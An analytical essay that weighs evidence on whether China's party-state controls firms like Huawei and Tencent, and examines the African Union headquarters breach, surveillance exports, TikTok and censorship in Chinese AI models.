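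A shareholding gives the state more formal influence than a loan does, because a shareholder can vote. The mapping report's example of part-ownership was iFlytek, which The Strategist also lists among the companies with party bodies. But part-ownership does not by itself amount to control, and a small holding may bring little more than dividends unless it is a "golden share" with special rights. To show that the state controls a company through a shareholding, Cave and her co-authors would need to establish what the shares allow the state to decide.

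Wang Xiaochuan, who ran the search company Sogou, said in 2018 that firms might have to set up a party committee or let state investors take a stake. He said those that went along could receive "massive support", while those that insisted on going their own way would find things "painful". His remark supports Cave, but he was describing rewards and penalties that a company weighs for itself, which suggests that companies have some choice and are not under the party's direct command.

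### Who owns Huawei?

Cave wrote that Huawei had "struggled to explain who exactly owns the company". On paper, a holding company owns all of the operating company, Ren owns about 1% of the holding company, and a "trade union committee" owns the other 99%.

Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, argue that the employees do not own Huawei in any ordinary sense. They hold "virtual shares", a contractual right to part of the profits, which they can't sell and lose when they leave. If the company closed, they would have no claim on what remained after it paid its debts. Chinese trade unions answer to higher union bodies and ultimately to the party, and a union that dissolves passes its assets up to the next level. Balding and Clarke conclude that if the committee is a genuine union and works as Chinese unions normally do, Huawei is effectively state-owned.

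Hawes says the condition is not met. Local rules issued in Shenzhen in 1997 told companies with employee shareholders to register the union as the holder of the shares, because the employees' committee had no legal personality. The union held the shares in name only and had no power to make decisions. The arrangement also avoids the fifty-shareholder limit on companies of Huawei's type. More than 86,000 Huawei employees elect a commission of 115 representatives, with one vote per virtual share, and the commission elects the board. Hawes found no credible evidence that any outsider, in government or elsewhere, helped choose directors. At state-owned enterprises, by contrast, the party's Central Organization Department vets senior managers.

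Hawes is more convincing about the state, because he can explain why a private company would have a union as its registered owner. Balding and Clarke are more convincing about the employees, since Hawes also says that the system favours senior managers, and Ren has a veto over important decisions in both accounts. Ren and a group of long-serving managers probably control the company. Cave's complaint about transparency still holds, but this conclusion does not support the idea that the party controls Huawei through its shares.

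### The crackdown of 2020 and 2021

Soon after Cave's articles, Beijing showed that it could act against companies that displeased it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within weeks the authorities stopped the stock-market flotation of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial partner. In December the Politburo promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The following July, regulators took action against the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed its shares in New York.

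Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, tried to stay out of trouble by pledging money to social causes. Johnson describes how it pledged 50 billion yuan in April 2021 and another 50 billion that August, a day after Xi gave a speech on "common prosperity", his programme for spreading wealth. Together, the pledges exceeded the company's profit for the first half of the year. Between the two pledges, a state newspaper attacked online games as "spiritual opium", and Tencent immediately limited how long teenagers could play.

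These events support Cave's suspicion that a large private company cannot defy the party for long. They also suggest that party committees had not been giving the party day-to-day control. If Alibaba's committee had been directing the company, Beijing would probably not have needed an antitrust investigation to make it comply. In its follow-up to the mapping project, described in The Strategist, ASPI said that the technology giants had grown over the previous decade under "relatively light regulatory oversight". That is hard to reconcile with close party direction in the years when Cave was first writing about them.

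Johnson thinks the crackdown changed the system permanently. He argues that Chinese firms are "no longer private in any meaningful sense of the word", and that party committees in large technology companies work like a parallel system of governance. He considers the main instrument of control to be the party's disciplinary commission, which investigates members for corruption and disloyalty. He also cites a September 2020 party directive on turning party organisations in private firms into "fighting fortresses". Hawes's figures stop in 2019, and the branches may have grown stronger since.

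Johnson goes further than Cave did, but much of his evidence is the party's own statements of intent, and he admits that evidence of how firms carry out its policies is "fragmentary". Hawes warns against taking the party's propaganda at face value, and a directive calling for party branches to become fortresses may mean that the existing ones were weak. The authorities' treatment of Ant and Didi is much stronger evidence than the directive, but it shows a state punishing companies from outside.

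### Mutual dependence

The "popular corporatism" that Stockmann and Luo (2025) describe in *The Digital Dilemma* fits this mixed record better than Johnson's fusion of party and company. The state can coerce platform companies or reward them with money and market access, but it lacks the expertise, data and reach to run a digital economy itself. Companies such as Tencent and Alibaba therefore become its consultants and take on paid work such as promoting the government's achievements online. In return, they gain some influence over policy. They also have a commercial reason to resist some official demands, because users who dislike censorship or fear for their privacy may post less or move to another platform. Stockmann and Luo find that the large platforms tend to censor less and are more reluctant to share user data with the state.

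Their evidence includes interviews with project managers at technology companies in 2015, government procurement notices, and two national surveys from 2008 and 2018. They acknowledge that they could not observe the conversations between political leaders and companies. Nearly all of this evidence predates the crackdown, and the work would be hard to repeat. Kuo (2026) notes in a *Transcript* interview with Stockmann and Luo that researchers can no longer carry out this kind of survey in China.

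Popular corporatism complicates Cave's view because it gives companies some bargaining power, though not independence, so their conduct is worth examining case by case. Stockmann and Luo write that the state can impose its will but "does not always choose to do so". Despite his scepticism, Hawes also doesn't claim that Huawei could refuse a direct order to help the security services. A government choosing a 5G supplier has to worry about the rare occasion when Beijing insists, and Cave's critics offer little reassurance about that risk.

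The bargaining may also protect foreigners less than it protects Chinese users. Tencent's customers at home have some influence because Beijing wants their trust as well as their data, but it doesn't need the trust of telephone users in Sydney. Huawei would still fear losing its foreign customers, who bring in about half its revenue. But the company would bear most of that loss, and the officials giving the order might think the intelligence was worth the loss.

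## What does the argument imply for data collection and surveillance technology abroad?

Cave's main evidence about data collection abroad comes from the African Union. The Chinese government built the organisation's US$200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa as a gift and paid for everything, including the office furniture. In January 2018 Le Monde reported, citing unnamed sources inside the organisation, that servers there had sent data to unknown machines in Shanghai between midnight and 2 am every night from January 2012 to January 2017. A sweep of the building also found microphones in desks and walls. The Financial Times soon published its own confirmation of the data theft.

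### Huawei's part in the African Union breach

That July, Cave reported in The Strategist that the main technology supplier, which press coverage had not named, was Huawei. She relied largely on the company's own website. The African Union Commission had signed a contract with Huawei on 4 January 2012, and the system was running by the first summit at the end of that month. Huawei sold the Commission a "desktop cloud", in which staff worked at simple terminals while their programs and files sat on central servers in the organisation's data centre. Huawei advertised this as safer than ordinary PCs, which viruses and thieves could attack one by one, but it also meant that anyone who got into the servers would find everything in one place.

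Cave then considers how the data could have been stolen without Huawei's complicity. An insider might have been at work for five years, the security might have been incompetent, or Huawei might never have noticed. The data might also have come from servers outside Huawei's control, since its Chinese rival ZTE had equipment in the building too. Cave thinks this less likely, because Huawei said it had deployed "all computing and storage resources" in the data centre. She argues that even if Huawei wasn't complicit, its failure to notice a theft that took place on some 1,825 nights in a row would itself be a national security concern.

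The contract, Huawei's description of its product and the Commission's later tenders for new firewalls are documented. The evidence for the nightly transfers comes from anonymous officials whom two newspapers found credible. Cave infers that Huawei should have noticed the transfers. This is the weakest part of the case, because a sales page doesn't show who was monitoring outgoing traffic once the system was running. It may have been the Commission's own technicians, whom Huawei had trained. In 2019 Cave wrote in The Strategist that Huawei "was responsible for protecting data from security threats", a firmer claim than the evidence she had published a year earlier supports.

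China's foreign ministry called Le Monde's report "utterly groundless and ridiculous". Huawei told the BBC in 2019 that its technology was not the source of any leak, and that the data-centre facilities it supplied had no storage or data-transfer functions. Its own website seems to contradict this. The contradiction doesn't show that Huawei took part in a theft, but it supports Cave's complaint that it is hard to get a straight answer from the company.

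Justin Sherman reviewed the affair in New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). He found no public evidence of a back door in Addis Ababa or of Huawei's complicity, and nobody has publicly explained how the data left. Charles Clancy, a former researcher at the US National Security Agency, had told Congress that the Chinese military could have installed its own tools without the supplier's knowledge. Sherman allowed that the incident might still be a reason for suspicion, depending on one's existing view of the Chinese government.

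The case is therefore a poor guide to what Huawei might have done in Australia. A government that builds and furnishes a building has many ways of listening in and may not need the computer supplier's help. Huawei would have had no such backer on site in an Australian telephone network. Cave's point about competence still stands, but a European supplier that overlooked five years of theft would fail the same test.

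The African Union kept working with Huawei. In mid-2019, according to Voice of America's *African Union Renews Huawei Alliance After Allegations of Spying*, the two signed a memorandum that widened their partnership to cover broadband, cloud computing, 5G and artificial intelligence. The Commission's chair, Moussa Faki, had categorically denied the spying allegations. Yet after discovering the transfers, the African Union had bought new servers, refused a Chinese offer to configure them and strengthened its encryption, which suggests its technicians believed something had happened. Price may explain much of the renewal, since Huawei sold at steep discounts and the Chinese government subsidised digital infrastructure across the continent.

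Huawei now also presents itself as a protector of African data. *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* (Jili, 2025) describes how several governments are investing in local data centres to depend less on America and Europe, and how Huawei is offering to help. But storing data locally only partly protects it. The African Union kept its files in Addis Ababa, and if Le Monde was right, they were still sent to Shanghai every night.

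### Austin's supply-chain objection

Greg Austin's advice to distrust all equipment applies well to the African Union. Le Monde also reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ had spied on the organisation's communications in 2009 and 2010, before the new building opened.

Austin's own example in The Strategist was Microsoft Windows. He wrote that cyber weapons the National Security Agency built on flaws in Windows had caused more documented breaches than any Huawei product, yet Australia's Defence Department used Windows. The comparison weakens Cave's argument less than it seems to, because Windows runs on so many computers that its flaws would do more total harm even if it were the safer product. Breach counts also don't show which supplier a hostile government could more easily direct.

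His other argument, that Australia has no "cyber border", is better. He guessed that about 95% of Australians relied on some Chinese-made system for their communications. He also thought much domestic internet traffic passed through foreign networks, including that of Britain's BT, which then used Huawei equipment. Keeping Huawei off Australian masts would not protect emails routed through BT.

### Hoffman on useful services

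Cave's cases mostly concern equipment. Her colleague Samantha Hoffman extended the worry about data to ordinary commercial services in a separate ASPI report of October 2019, which she summarised in Open Forum's *Engineering consent*. Hoffman's example is GTCOM, a translation company whose state-owned parent answers to the party's Central Propaganda Department. Customers give GTCOM text to translate, so the company gets their data without hacking. It keeps this text, adds material from news and social media in more than 65 languages, and uses it all to make products that include propaganda and intelligence tools for the party-state. Zheng, in *China harvesting data on global scale, Australian report warns*, adds that Hoffman found a cooperation agreement between GTCOM and a firm that supplies data displays to Chinese police, including in Xinjiang.

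The mechanism is plausible, and Hoffman documents it for GTCOM using the company's own statements. GTCOM's figures are probably loose, since it advertises ten terabytes of data a day from one platform and two to three petabytes a year, but ten terabytes a day would be more than 3.5 petabytes a year. GTCOM is also an unusually easy case because it is state-owned and openly contributes to state security. Hoffman extends the point to its partners Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, arguing that the party-state allows them to operate and its security laws bind everyone. That argument concerns what the state could demand, and Hoffman provides no record of what it has received.

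ASPI made the same point when it relaunched the mapping project in 2021. It argued in The Strategist that an adversary that controls the flow of data in normal business can simply take the data without launching an attack.

### What the database counts

For *Mapping China's Technology Giants*, the researchers recorded each company's points of presence abroad, such as laboratories, data centres, undersea cables and police contracts, and placed them on a public map with links to further information. They also profiled each company, and the November 2019 update added each company's activities in Xinjiang to its profile.

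The first version covered 12 companies and 75 smart city projects, most of them involving Huawei. Such projects may include facial recognition and number-plate readers, but also parking meters. By November, the site covered 23 companies and listed 115 smart city or public security projects and 295 "surveillance relationships" in 96 countries, according to figures that JD Supra reproduced. At least some of the growth must come from adding camera and facial-recognition specialists such as Dahua and SenseTime, so it doesn't measure seven months of new sales.

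The 2021 relaunch added Ant Group, Inspur, Ping An Technology and the security-scanner maker Nuctech, and covered 27 companies in more than 3,800 entries. ASPI also advertised over 38,000 data points, or about ten per entry. About 130 entries recorded pandemic donations.

A map like this is good evidence of reach, because a government can see which Chinese suppliers are already in the country and where else they have worked, and anyone can check an entry against its links. It is a much weaker measure of surveillance. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, which used ASPI's data, points out that one agreement may cover a whole country and another a single neighbourhood. Some projects barely work, and Weber and Ververis, in *China's Surveillance State*, could confirm only 13 known safe cities as at least semi-operational. ASPI itself reported that Huawei's projects in Pakistan had run into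 political, technical and financial trouble. Sellers also exaggerate, and Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports*, contrasts ASPI's figure of 43 countries with Huawei's claim of more than 100.

A count also cannot establish that Beijing has access to the data. A researcher would need to know where the servers are, who holds the administrator passwords and whether the supplier maintains the system remotely. Beijing's intent is even harder to establish. IRI's *PRC Export of Surveillance and Security Technologies* (2024), from an American democracy-promotion institute, argues that surveillance exports help Beijing's policy goals. They may well do so, but that would not show that Beijing planned the sales.

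### Zimbabwe, Xinjiang and TikTok

The case studies in the joint November 2019 report show how data collection and surveillance are connected. In one, CloudWalk, a facial-recognition company from Guangzhou, signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government in 2018 for a national system. CloudWalk had trained its software mostly on Asian faces and needed data on African ones. According to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*, the government was to share a database of millions of Zimbabwean faces with the company.

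If the exchange went ahead as planned, a foreign government gave personal data to CloudWalk, a Chinese company, possibly without the consent of the people in the pictures. CloudWalk had an obvious commercial motive, because a system that recognises darker skin will sell in other countries. Cave's legal argument implies that Chinese intelligence could ask the company for the images, but not that it has them.

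Zimbabweans have a more immediate reason to worry about their own government than about Beijing. Biometric Update reported in 2022 that some voters wondered how the ruling party knew so much about them after it sent them targeted text messages. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) describes a later US$100 million contract, under which the government spent US$20 million in 2020 on the first phase of a police surveillance grid with Huawei. For a Zimbabwean journalist, the Zimbabwean government may be the greater danger even if no data ever reaches Beijing. Australia's concern about 5G was only about Beijing, so evidence about Zimbabwean policing does little to support it.

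The strongest evidence in this part of Cave's work concerns the companies' conduct in Xinjiang. Huawei's global cybersecurity officer, John Suffolk, said in 2019 that the company dealt with security services there only through third parties, but the November report cites official Chinese sources that contradict him. According to NDTV, a Xinjiang government website quoted a Huawei director in 2018 promising "a new era of smart policing" together with the Public Security Bureau. The regional police and Huawei also agreed to set up a laboratory for the "intelligent security industry" in Urumqi, where an official thanked the company for its technical support. In 2021 The Washington Post also found Huawei presentations that, according to techyes (2021), described Urumqi police using a facial recognition system to catch a fugitive.

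Official records clearly contradict one of Huawei's statements, which matters to buyers judging whether the company is candid. Buyers may also not want to fund a company that does this work for the police, whatever the risk to their own networks. This evidence doesn't show whether Huawei would spy in Australia, and the direct police contracts don't prove that the party runs the company.

The report treats TikTok as a possible channel for censorship as well as surveillance. Its evidence is mostly about the parent company, ByteDance, which had worked with Xinjiang's internet police and signed an agreement with the Ministry of Public Security in April 2019 to promote the police. Cave and colleagues argued from this that TikTok's growth meant the party could try to shape what foreigners see, as it already did with Chinese-language media overseas.

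In *TikTok A “Vector For Censorship And Surveillance”*, TikTok told the trade magazine B&T that Beijing had never asked it to remove content and that it would refuse if asked. It admitted its early moderation rules had been blunt, and it had just apologised for locking out an American teenager who posted about the Uyghurs. There is good documentation of ByteDance's work for the police, but not of any instruction from Beijing about TikTok's foreign users.

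### Who spreads digital authoritarianism?

Critics say this literature overstates China's role. Richard Heeks and seven colleagues at the University of Manchester reviewed the research on China's digital expansion, and ICTworks' *Is China Exporting Digital Authoritarianism to Developing Countries?* (2023) reprints their section on surveillance. They found many claims about what might happen but little causal evidence. The most careful study they cite, by van der Lugt in 2021, tested each part of the usual account of Ethiopia separately. It found little or no evidence that China trained local officials in surveillance, that the government specifically wanted Chinese tools, or that it turned to China because others refused to sell. Ethiopia chose its own technology, and the Chinese side seemed to want profit.

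Companies outside China also sell surveillance technology to authoritarian governments. The Lowy Institute's *Digital authoritarianism not just a China problem* traces Ethiopia's surveillance partly to equipment from France, Italy, Germany and Britain. It also notes that exhibitors from 16 countries attended the first security trade show held by China's Ministry of Public Security, and that the Canadian company Nortel sold technology for intercepting calls and tracking internet users to Chinese police. The article concludes that rules on surveillance exports should apply to companies from every country.

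This is a serious objection to the claim that Beijing is exporting its political system according to a plan. It weakens the November 2019 report's narrower claim less, because a company interested only in profit can still take abroad what it developed for authoritarian needs at home. Demand from buyers also doesn't excuse the seller, just as it doesn't excuse Nortel.

The Manchester review also draws clear distinctions between sellers. Hikvision and Dahua make around 40% of the world's surveillance cameras. Chinese firms more often run the systems they install, are closer to their government, and face no pressure at home over whom they sell to. Running a system matters most for Cave's argument about data, because an operator can see what a company that only ships cameras can't. Feldstein's 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in 75 countries and Chinese suppliers in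 63 of them. Feldstein also found that autocratic governments were more likely than liberal democracies to abuse the technology. A ban on Chinese equipment in a country like Zimbabwe might therefore change the brand of camera but leave policing much the same. Stronger privacy law and courts would do more to limit abuse, where a government is willing to accept them.

Bernot, Cooney-O'Donoghue and Mann (2024) draw a similar lesson from TikTok in *Governing Chinese technologies*. They prefer the European Union's approach, which tries to protect citizens' data in general, to measures against particular platforms. General rules would also cover abuses by Western companies. But these rules depend on companies obeying them, and Cave worries that a secret government order could override a company's promises.

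### Chinese AI models

ASPI has since studied the models behind chatbots. In *The party’s AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested how Chinese models handle 200 images likely to trigger censorship and found controls at several layers, from the model to the services around it. They also describe the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, where iFlytek is a major supplier, and a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller firms. Cave is not among the authors or the people they thank, and she doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Chinese AI models in 2025 or 2026.

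The study strengthens one part of the older argument. Article 7 is vague about what a company must do, whereas a 2025 Chinese standard for generative AI sets numerical requirements. Developers must reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" material, and test a model with at least 2,000 questions across 31 categories of risk. Anyone with access to the model can look for the effects of these rules, which is impossible with a secret intelligence order. But censorship in a model's answers is not evidence that its users' data goes to Beijing.

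The question has become more pressing because so many people outside China now use Chinese AI models. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts their share of global AI workloads at 30% by the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier. Much like Austin, it also says that the software supply chain for AI is extremely hard to audit wherever a model comes from. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, goes further than Cave did, saying that the party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector".

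But the risk to data depends heavily on how a customer runs the model. According to a Lowy Institute article, Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen alongside 12 other models, and Airbnb's chief executive says Chinese companies have no access to the data. A firm that runs an open model on its own isolated servers can keep its customers' data from the developer, but a telephone operator that needs Huawei's engineers and software updates for years can't cut Huawei off in the same way. The downloaded model may still avoid subjects that its developer had to exclude under Beijing's rules.
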